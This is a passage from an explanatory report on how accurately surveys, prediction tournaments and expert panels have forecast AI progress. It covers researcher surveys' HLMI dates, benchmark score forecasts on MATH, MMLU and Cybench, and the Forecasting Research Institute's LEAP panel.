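| 17 | 91% | 32% | 26% | 50% |
| 30 | 98% | 50% | 41% | 63% |
| 40 | 100% | 60% | 50% | 70% |

The median of their 50% answers is 30 years, but the average curve reaches 50% after only about 17 years. By then Ana is 91% sure the milestone has arrived, which adds 30 percentage points to the average, so Ben and Chloe together need to add only 20. If Chloe had answered "never", the average would have reached 50% after 31 years, while the median would still have been 30.

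The gap is smaller in the real data. Among the 2023 respondents who gave years for HLMI, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, and their average curve reaches 50% after 17 years.

### How far the calculation moves the result

Adamczewski tested each step in his reanalysis of the 2023 data. The gamma curves can fit an individual's answers badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He estimated informally that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. When he used curves that passed exactly through every point, the combined forecast hardly changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

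The method of combining the curves matters more. An analyst can take the median probability for each year instead of the mean. In the example above, the median follows Ben's curve. In the real data, the median curve starts below the mean and later overtakes it, because a minority who think a milestone is close raise the mean in the early years, and a minority who think it is very distant lower the mean in later years. The median therefore gives a narrower range of dates. Adamczewski chose it mainly for convenience and had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

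The mean also gives little weight to the difference between an unlikely event and an extremely unlikely one. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, their mean is 5.5%. If the second says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%. An alternative, the geometric mean of the odds, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use it for his main result, because a single forecast of exactly 0% or 100% overrides all the others. He found that the published HLMI curve roughly matches what this method would give if every forecast below 10% were raised to 10% and every forecast above 90% were lowered to 90%. That adjustment seems strange, given that the team had asked respondents for their 10% and 90% years.

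His preferred analysis gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published HLMI curve gives 2031, 2047 and 2110 for the same probabilities. Most of the 26-year difference at 50% comes from his decision to merge HLMI with a separate question about automating every occupation, for which respondents gave much later dates. When he kept the questions apart, his method gave almost the same 50% years as the original method.

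### Asking for years or for probabilities

The wording of the HLMI question also had a large effect. As in 2016, a random half of the respondents gave years and the rest gave probabilities. In 2023, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2040 among those who gave years and in 2057 among those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 comes from averaging the two halves' forecasts.

The effect appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The median respondent who gave years said the chance would reach 50% in 20 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance within 20 years at 30%. For the automation of retail sales jobs, the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance by 2043 at 50%, but about 85% of those who gave years expected it to reach 50% by then.

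The effect was just as large in 2022. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports 29 years for those who gave years and 46 for those who gave probabilities, a gap of 17 years. Both figures fell by 12 years between the rounds. Changes in the forecasts over time are therefore more reliable than the dates themselves, as long as the wording stays the same.

Nobody knows whether asking for years or for probabilities produces better forecasts, as the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges. Ten years after the 2016 survey, the respondents who gave years had come closer to the number of tasks that AI achieved, but those who gave probabilities had a slightly better Brier score.

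The 2047 date therefore results from giving each wording to half of the sample. With only one wording, the same researchers would have produced either 2040 or 2057. Quoting both dates, with the question that led to each, would be more informative. Few writers give even the alternative dates already available. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted its dates for full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later date for occupations.

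Changes of wording also make separate surveys hard to compare. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 took part. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives the survey's median as a 50% chance by 2060 that machines could do almost all the tasks that people can currently do. The HLMI dates from 2016 and 2022 were almost identical, at 2061 and 2060. But "almost all" tasks is a lower bar than the "every" task of HLMI, so the 2019 researchers should have given an earlier date if their views were the same. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* cautions that the 2019 team changed so many questions that much of its data is not directly comparable.

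### Forecasts for the 39 tasks

The 2023 questionnaire repeated the 32 tasks from 2016 and added seven. In the combined forecasts, 33 of the 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The other six were two tasks in mathematics, two in machine learning research, wiring a new house, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. These were forecast to reach a 50% chance of being feasible in 12 to 27 years.

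Of the 32 tasks included in both surveys, 21 had earlier forecast dates in 2023 than in 2022, and 11 had later ones. On average, the forecast date moved one year earlier. Because 14 months had passed between the surveys, the average expected wait fell by a little over two years.

Most of the individual changes could be due to chance. Among respondents who gave years, the team found a statistically significant fall in the expected time remaining for seven of the 32 tasks, when chance alone would produce one or two. Five of the seven involve language: learning to translate speech from subtitled films, transcription, open-ended factual questions, questions with no settled answer, and writing a bestseller. This is consistent with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

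Compared with 2016, however, most forecast dates moved later. The journal paper compares 18 tasks across the surveys, and 15 of them had later dates in the newer rounds. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 medians for all 32 tasks and found that 27 dates moved later and five moved earlier. The five were the two mathematics tasks, writing a bestseller, translating a newly discovered language and writing simple Python programs. Over those six years, the typical date moved three years later.

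Some of these delays were reasonable, since by 2022 no robot could fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant and no program had beaten the best people at Angry Birds. Alexander suspects that dates also moved back because many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for a difficult but possible task. He thinks the same number would sound right in any year, so the predicted date would move back a year with each year that passed. Consistent with this, 16 of the 32 medians in 2022 were exactly five years and another six were exactly ten.

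### Future dates for things AI had already done

The team kept every task from 2016 in the later rounds, even those that AI had arguably achieved, so that the results would be comparable. In 2022 the median respondent gave all of them a date in the future. These are the 11 tasks that Alexander counted as achieved by June 2023, with his own dates for when AI managed them:

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Achieved |
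|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, World Series standard | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group images into unfamiliar classes | late 2020 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | 2021 |
| Simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | late 2026 | 2022 |
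| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain game moves to a layman | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| High-grade history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

Alexander considered whether the milestones AI had already reached were, in effect, trick questions. A researcher who sees "play poker well enough to win the World Series" on a list of future milestones may assume it means something harder than what AI has already done. He therefore looked at five tasks that, by the judges' verdicts he used, AI first achieved with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released almost four months after the survey closed. Even for these tasks, the median forecasts were between four and ten years.

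He reported that nine tasks had come earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none later. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because every median in that survey was 2024 or later and he was writing in June 2023, so no task could yet have come late. His better evidence is that eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should come that early. The eight are far from independent mistakes, though, because several had been achieved before anyone answered the survey and others arrived together with ChatGPT.

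The 2022 medians look more accurate after four years. Respondents gave 22 of the tasks a median of five years or less, so AI should have met about 11 of them by the summer of 2027. By the verdicts in the earlier table of all 32 tasks, it had met 14 by December 2026, or between 10 and 18 depending on the doubtful cases. AI had met five of the 14 before the survey (the four oldest achievements above and the Atari games). Excluding those five leaves 9 of 17, or about half. The researchers were therefore reasonably good at judging how many of the remaining tasks AI would meet within about five years, but much worse at judging what it could already do and what it was about to do.

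One defence of the respondents is that they may have read the questions strictly, taking "as well as a human" to mean reliably, in every case, and "feasible" to mean more than a promising demonstration. The full wording supports this for some tasks. For simple factual questions, the standard was an expert with internet access, and the first ChatGPT fell short of it, so a median of late 2026 was not clearly wrong. Explaining game moves had to work for any game that a machine plays well, which is also demanding. The history essay had to earn high grades, and the median of 2025 was only about two years late.

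Strict wording doesn't explain why the median respondent put AI ten years away from answering questions that have no settled answer, such as what causes birth and death rates to fall as countries develop. The survey asked only for "good answers", with no comparison to an expert. Strict wording also explains little about the transcription forecast. The standard was modest, and Whisper largely met it the month after the survey closed.

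The forecasts look worse under a strict reading of "feasible". The survey's definition allowed a lab up to a year to build the system. ChatGPT came out within four months, so everything it could do was already feasible when the researchers answered, and the correct answer for those tasks was zero years.

The 2023 survey worded the tasks the same way, but by then ChatGPT was familiar. Among the respondents who gave years, the average wait (leaving out extreme answers) fell by five years for answering questions with no settled answer and by almost three for transcription. If strict reading of the tasks fully explained the 2022 dates, the answers should have changed little, so lack of knowledge about recent language models must explain part of those dates.

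The same test suggests that many respondents weren't checking the state of the field. AI had already played poker and grouped images at the level the survey described before 2022, but the expected wait for poker fell by one year, about what the passing of time would produce, and the expected wait for grouping images fell by less than three months. Respondents could type zero for such a task, and a few did in 2022, but the questionnaire had no option for "already done", and each person had only a few minutes per task. In 2023 the researchers ranked simple Python programs and the history essay as the two soonest of the 39 tasks, followed by Angry Birds.

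## Forecasts of benchmark scores, 2021 to 2026

In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers gave future dates for several things AI had already done. That mistake is harder to make with a benchmark, because whoever sets the question can tell forecasters the best score so far. Forecasters then predict the score on a stated date, often only a year away. Most such forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 were too low, some by a wide margin. The median forecasts for the end of 2025 were much closer, and almost exact on two of five benchmarks.

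### Steinhardt's forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays its members for accurate predictions. Members predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test whether a system can recognize actions in videos (Something Something v2) and label photographs subtly altered to fool it (adversarial CIFAR-10).

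| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

For MATH and MMLU, the results fell outside the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. AI almost reached the 2025 figure in the first year. Steinhardt had found even the 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

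The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on the forecasts' target date. Steinhardt (2023) recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* that Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50%. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, so the size of the 2022 miss is partly due to the publication date. But 50% was also well above the forecasts for 2023 and 2024, and a one-day delay would not have made those accurate.

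The forecasters could have allowed for a jump like this, because few systems had attempted MATH and scores on a new benchmark can rise very fast once researchers start working on it. On an older language benchmark, LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. But the paper that introduced MATH had reported that larger models did only slightly better, and that big gains would require new methods. Extending that trend would have given a low forecast.

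Steinhardt considered whether the contest itself caused the underestimate. Prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range a forecaster could enter. He had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026 without that limit. They also underestimated progress despite the better pay and software, giving roughly a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50.3%, which AI reached in 2022.

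In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The outcomes were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the latter from OpenAI's GPT-4. Both were close to the middle of his forecasts, at the 41st and 66th percentiles respectively. He judged that the crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed on MMLU. In mid-July their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, which he publicly called too low because combining two already published methods should give about 74%. They had another month to revise, but the outcome still fell far outside their range.

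Because he published his reasoning, readers can check whether he was right for the reasons he gave. He had listed the ways in which MATH scores might improve and could easily imagine a gain of 14 points. The actual gain was about 19 points. He later attributed about 11 of them to GPT-4's size and training and 8 to training the model on its own written-out solutions. His list included most of this, although he had forgotten that new models are usually trained on more data as well as being larger. This is some evidence of skill, but from only two benchmarks in one year.

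The rules also affected his result. The OpenAI paper that set the MATH record described another method that scored about 10 points higher but used training data that the benchmark's rules excluded. Counting that method would have raised the outcome to nearly 80%. In the comments on Steinhardt's review, readers argued about a later result of 84.3% from a system that could run computer code, since human contestants can't use calculators. A question about a benchmark score leaves less room for such disputes than a question about whether AI can write a good history essay, but it still needs a rule on which results count.

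### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Metaculus did less well on a wider set of questions. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and accurate forecasters could win prizes. Prieto (2023) analyzed the 69 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

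He used a log score, which suits numerical forecasts better than the Brier score. It compares the probability density a forecast gave to the true value with that of a flat forecast over the whole allowed range. A score of 0 means the forecast was no better than a flat one, and each additional point means the density was twice as high. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, or about 1.6 times the flat density. Metaculus's average for all numerical questions was 2.17, or about 4.5 times. Roughly 30% of the tournament forecasts did worse than a flat one.

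Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus replied that this comparison was unfair. Many of the AI questions closed to new forecasts more than a year before the outcome, which is unusual on the site, and Prieto scored each forecast as it stood at closing. Prieto accepted this as an important caveat. A larger analysis by Metaculus, covering 152 AI questions, found that the forecasts beat chance more clearly than critics had claimed but still scored below the site's average.

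Taken together, the tournament forecasts were neither too high nor too low, because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as technology companies' market values, but that could be due to chance.

Prieto doubted that the questions that weren't about benchmarks measured AI progress well enough to show that AI improves faster on tests than it spreads through the world. Some asked about the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others asked about the number of papers in a six-month period, which depends on conference deadlines. The largest errors about computing came from a temporary rise in the price of graphics chips. He was more confident about the benchmarks.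 He thought there was about an 80% chance that Metaculus really had been underestimating progress on them, but he expected forecasters to learn from the experience.

An earlier and smaller Metaculus series, in 2019 and 2020, averaged 1.766 on its 11 numerical questions. Its forecasters were a mix of the site's best performers and specialists in AI safety. They may have been more skilled, or their questions may have been easier, but 11 questions are too few to tell which.

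### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested AI specialists and superforecasters on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes its stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and after further debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, compared with a median of 16 minutes for the 2023 researcher survey.

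By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) summarizes them, and the four AI results below are among the main surprises in it. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
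| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The four outcomes are far from independent, since they all depended on how quickly language models improved. If that single cause explained all of them, they would favor the specialists' forecasts over the superforecasters' by roughly 3 to 1. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

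The olympiad is an annual mathematics contest for high-school students, and AI systems first reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The early-arrival bias that Lehmann described applies to the probabilities of 8.6% and 2.3%, which look especially poor. The organizers had asked for the year of the first gold, so the question would still be open if AI had failed in 2025. The three questions about scores had fixed dates, which makes them better, though less striking, evidence that forecasts were too low.

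The superforecasters guessed too low partly because some of them had not heard about Minerva, which had just scored 50% on MATH. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Steinhardt suggests that the specialists did better partly because they had heard about Minerva in time. Exchanging information led the superforecasters to give much higher forecasts in the final stage, though these were still too low. At least one participant cited the failure of the 2021 Hypermind forecasts as a reason to expect faster progress.

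Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, the specialists' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

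Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The specialists' better AI forecasts may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field as much as a better understanding of AI.

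The median of many forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation. Choosing one group of participants over the other would have improved accuracy much less.

The Forecasting Research Institute also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to trust. It compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with the probabilities they had given for various catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. This is a fairly weak test, because the participants differed little in accuracy and few of the questions concerned AI. Still, neither optimists nor pessimists about long-term risk can yet cite the tournament as support. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and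 specialists 9%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The forecasters who did best on benchmarks were not established AI researchers, and most were not superforecasters. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers and X followers to predict several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analyzed the results.

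The respondents had largely selected themselves. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, earlier than the 2047 date from the researchers surveyed in 2023. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

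OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, while the survey was open. The model raised the best scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, so the table gives the best scores before and after the announcement where they differ. The last column covers the about 40% of respondents who also gave a valid 80% range.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
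|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

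RE-Bench is not a percentage. A score of 0 matches the code that the system starts with, and 1 matches a human expert's solution.

On average, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly what well-calibrated forecasters would achieve. This average may be slightly too high, because Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and found two likely reasons. Some respondents had noted that the tasks were hard but didn't extrapolate from recent progress. Others overestimated how reluctant labs would be to publish high scores, thinking that evidence of hacking ability would bring unwelcome scrutiny.

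The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The median among people who answered before o3 was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it, so combining the two groups gave a figure that was almost exactly right. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the final score came from Epoch AI, which usually gets somewhat lower results. The best score in Epoch AI's test of o3 was 18.7%.

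The RE-Bench match is also imprecise, because the outcome was the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher. OSWorld's organizers changed most of its tasks during the year. Differences of one or two points on these benchmarks therefore mean little, but none of these problems could explain the 20-point miss on Cybench.

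Forecasts about AI's effects outside benchmarks were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but actual revenue reached $30.4 billion, and only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained that figure. Part of the error came from starting with an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the true total, at the top of the growth rates that many respondents used, would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem when about 0.6% did.

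Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 earned by answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before its outcome was known.

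A second survey, for 2026, closed on January 25. Its questions cover benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what people can do. The forecasts are for the whole year, so they can't be scored fairly until it ends.

*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of the second survey, says that AI would "naively" seem to be on course to reach human level by 2030, because respondents to the first survey were about right on benchmarks and expected human-level AI by then. The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. But the first survey gives little support for 2030 in particular. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly higher than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could be chance. As in the XPT, short-term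 accuracy did not show whose long-range forecasts were better.

People who make the same correct forecast of a benchmark score, such as 82% on Cybench, can still disagree about what the score implies. One may expect a system that solves most benchmark problems to be close to replacing researchers. Another may think benchmarks leave out most of what makes research difficult, such as unclear goals and large, untidy projects.

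### Trend lines as a rival to judgment

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' forecasts in the XPT with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either rule. The median of their forecasts may have done a little better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The participants did poorly, but this result depends on which questions the organizers asked. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Predicting no change works well for such questions but would have been useless for the MATH benchmark.

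Trend lines have a mixed record on AI benchmarks. A straight line eventually rises above 100%, the maximum score, so analysts often use an S-shaped curve instead. This assumes that the log-odds, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), rise by the same amount each year, where *s* is the score as a fraction. MMLU scores rose from 44% in 2021 to 67.5% in June 2022, which increased the log-odds by 0.97. Another increase of the same size gives about 85% for June 2023. The actual score was 86.4%, so this simple calculation would have been much closer than the median forecast of 72.5% from Hypermind's paid forecasters.

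The same calculation fails for MATH. The score rose from 6.9% to 50.3%, and another equal increase would have given 93%, but the outcome was 69.6%. Two scores can't show whether the change between them was a steady trend or a single jump. The problem was even greater for FrontierMath, where the best score rose from 2% to about 24% within a month or so of the benchmark's release. A writer at Epoch AI considered 75% a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025, partly based on simulations of past benchmark progress, and later concluded that he had put too much weight on o3. Metaculus forecasters were also too optimistic at one point, with a forecast of 64.7% for the end of 2025, listed beside Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022).

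Some of the AI Digest respondents also extended trends, which worked better on some benchmarks than on others. Respondents whose Cybench forecasts were inaccurate had often ignored the trend, but several who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified had relied on the trend for that benchmark. They argued that scores usually climb quickly to the maximum once they reach the steep part of the curve. The highest score was 80.9%, although different models had together solved 87% of the problems.

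A trend line is most useful as a starting point, with forecasters giving reasons for any departure from it. It works better with several scores from different systems than with one dramatic result. It can't predict the first large jump on a benchmark that every system has so far failed.

### Horizon, group or question

The AI Digest respondents did well at forecasting one year ahead, while the XPT participants did badly at forecasting two or three years ahead. The other evidence gives little support to the idea that the shorter horizon explains the difference. Steinhardt's first forecasts covered less than a year and included the worst miss of all.

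Those forecasts also allow a direct comparison of accuracy across horizons, because the same people predicted MATH scores for several dates. For June 2022, they predicted a rise of 5.8 points, which was 13% of the actual rise of 43.4. For June 2023, they predicted 22% of a larger rise. Their error in points was larger at the longer horizon, but they predicted a slightly larger share of the change. Prieto likewise found no relation between horizon and accuracy in the Metaculus tournament, though most of the horizons there differed by only a year or two.

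Recent one-year forecasts have also been wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert on the institute's LEAP panel predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Newer models soon scored higher.

There is better evidence that the choice of forecasters matters. In the summer of 2022, crowds on Metaculus and Hypermind both forecast the MMLU score for the same date. Metaculus did well and Hypermind did badly, even though Hypermind's deadline was later. One XPT participant who had also used Hypermind thought its members were less informed about AI. The same participant had skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score, months before OpenAI published it.

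How people give their forecasts also matters. In 2022 Steinhardt believed, based on informal conversations, that AI experts would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. A year later he found that experts who had written down probabilities, with a small reward for accuracy, did better than superforecasters. He suspected that this was partly because they had made more effort and partly because experts who choose to make formal forecasts are unusually good at it. The AI Digest respondents were also volunteers with a strong interest in the subject, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how AI professionals in general would have done.

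Accuracy depended more on whether forecasts were made before or after a breakthrough than on how far ahead they looked. Forecasts for MATH were far too low before Minerva and about right afterwards. Those for FrontierMath were too low before o3 and slightly too high afterwards. Many of the AI Digest respondents had the advantage of answering just after o3 had shown what the new reasoning models could do. The Hypermind crowd is an important exception, because it knew about the recent jump on MMLU and still failed to anticipate GPT-4.

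The 2021 and 2025 forecasts were also closer in accuracy than their misses in percentage points suggest. The median AI Digest forecast for Cybench predicted 57% of the actual rise in scores, and the 2021 forecasters predicted 56% of the actual rise on MMLU. The MMLU forecast counted as a failure because the outcome fell outside its 90% range, whereas 70% of respondents' 80% ranges for Cybench contained the outcome. The 2025 forecasters benefited from giving wider ranges, which Hypermind's software had made difficult in 2021.

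People who expect fast progress may also have looked accurate in 2025 only because progress was fast, whether or not they understood the causes. The five AI Digest benchmarks depend on many of the same models, so they provide much less than five independent tests. A year of slow progress would be more informative, because it would show whether the same people can predict a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with records of each type of forecaster's accuracy. These tournaments would eventually provide such a test.

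In a much larger study, published in PNAS in October 2026, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering 12 subjects over a decade. According to the abstract, quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, events given a certain probability happened about that often. *The knowability of the future*, an earlier version of the paper, adds that forecasts were well calibrated even early on, when little information was available. This is further evidence that a long horizon does not by itself make forecasts biased, although it may make them less informative.

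For technology, however, Avi Blizovsky's *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* (2026), in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan*, reports that the study found forecasts were systematically too high. Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have usually been too low. The early-arrival bias can't explain the difference, because it makes events look more frequent than forecasters expected. The more likely reason is that "technology" covers many kinds of event besides benchmark scores. A forecaster can underestimate how much a model will improve and still overestimate the chance that a company will release a product by a given date. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts were also too low for benchmarks but too high for computing power and published papers.

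## The expert panel that began in 2025

The researcher surveys questioned mostly new people each time, so when the median moved, it was hard to tell whether people had changed their minds or different people had replied. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month. The institute plans to run the panel for at least three years and repeat some questions every year. By July 2026 it had run ten surveys, which it calls waves.

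### How the panel works

The institute looked for experts a policymaker was likely to consult. It found computer scientists through citations and top-rated conference papers, economists mostly through their work on new technology, industry staff through their work on leading models or their jobs at well-funded companies, and policy researchers through the staff pages of think tanks. Over the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Twenty of the 339 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

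Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. Most of the public group had already taken part in long studies for the institute, so they are probably more diligent than people who answer an ordinary opinion poll.

Each survey has five or six questions. Panelists give a probability for an event and usually their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for a quantity. They see the latest figures and the resolution rules before answering, and they write down their reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters earn $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons.

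Several of these features correct weaknesses in the researcher surveys, which gave each respondent a few randomly chosen tasks, a few minutes for each and no reward for accuracy. Showing panelists the latest figures also makes them less likely to predict something that has already happened, as many researchers did in 2022. Even so, according to Murphy and colleagues, the institute had to correct forecasts that put a future record on a mathematics benchmark below the record panelists had just been shown.

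The background figures can also mislead panelists. When forecasting the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, they saw an estimate of 2%, and the median expert predicted 18% for 2030. The economists who produced the estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast was a ninefold increase from the original estimate but only about a fourfold increase from the revised midpoint, and nobody knows what the panelists would have predicted if they had seen the higher figure. Because they all see the same background information, a mistake in it can push all their forecasts in the same direction, and taking the median does not remove this error.

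Recruitment is still a weakness. Of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists for the four fields, 280 (7%) completed a survey. That is less than half the response rate of the 2023 researcher survey, although LEAP requires far more work. In industry the response rate was only 3.5%. The rest of the panel came from other sources, including recommendations.

Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people first invited but 8% of those who responded. The share with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, was 14% among those invited and 28% among those who responded. The institute defines such ties broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. When the institute reweighted the answers to restore the original proportions, the medians hardly changed. But reweighting can't add the knowledge of the lab staff who didn't respond,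 and several people who joined skip questions on which they have inside information.

### What the first waves found

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts from the first three waves for which it was clear whether a higher answer meant faster or slower progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. For example, the median member of the public expected people to use generative AI in 10% of work hours by 2030, compared with the experts' 18%. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, asked for several dates and percentiles, so they provide much less evidence than 68 independent forecasts would.

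The groups' forecasts also overlap a great deal. Excluding ties, a random expert would forecast faster progress than a random member of the public about 58% of the time, and faster progress than a random superforecaster about 55% of the time. Superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of the forecasts, and they expected less progress in 26%. They expected more progress only on drugs discovered with AI.

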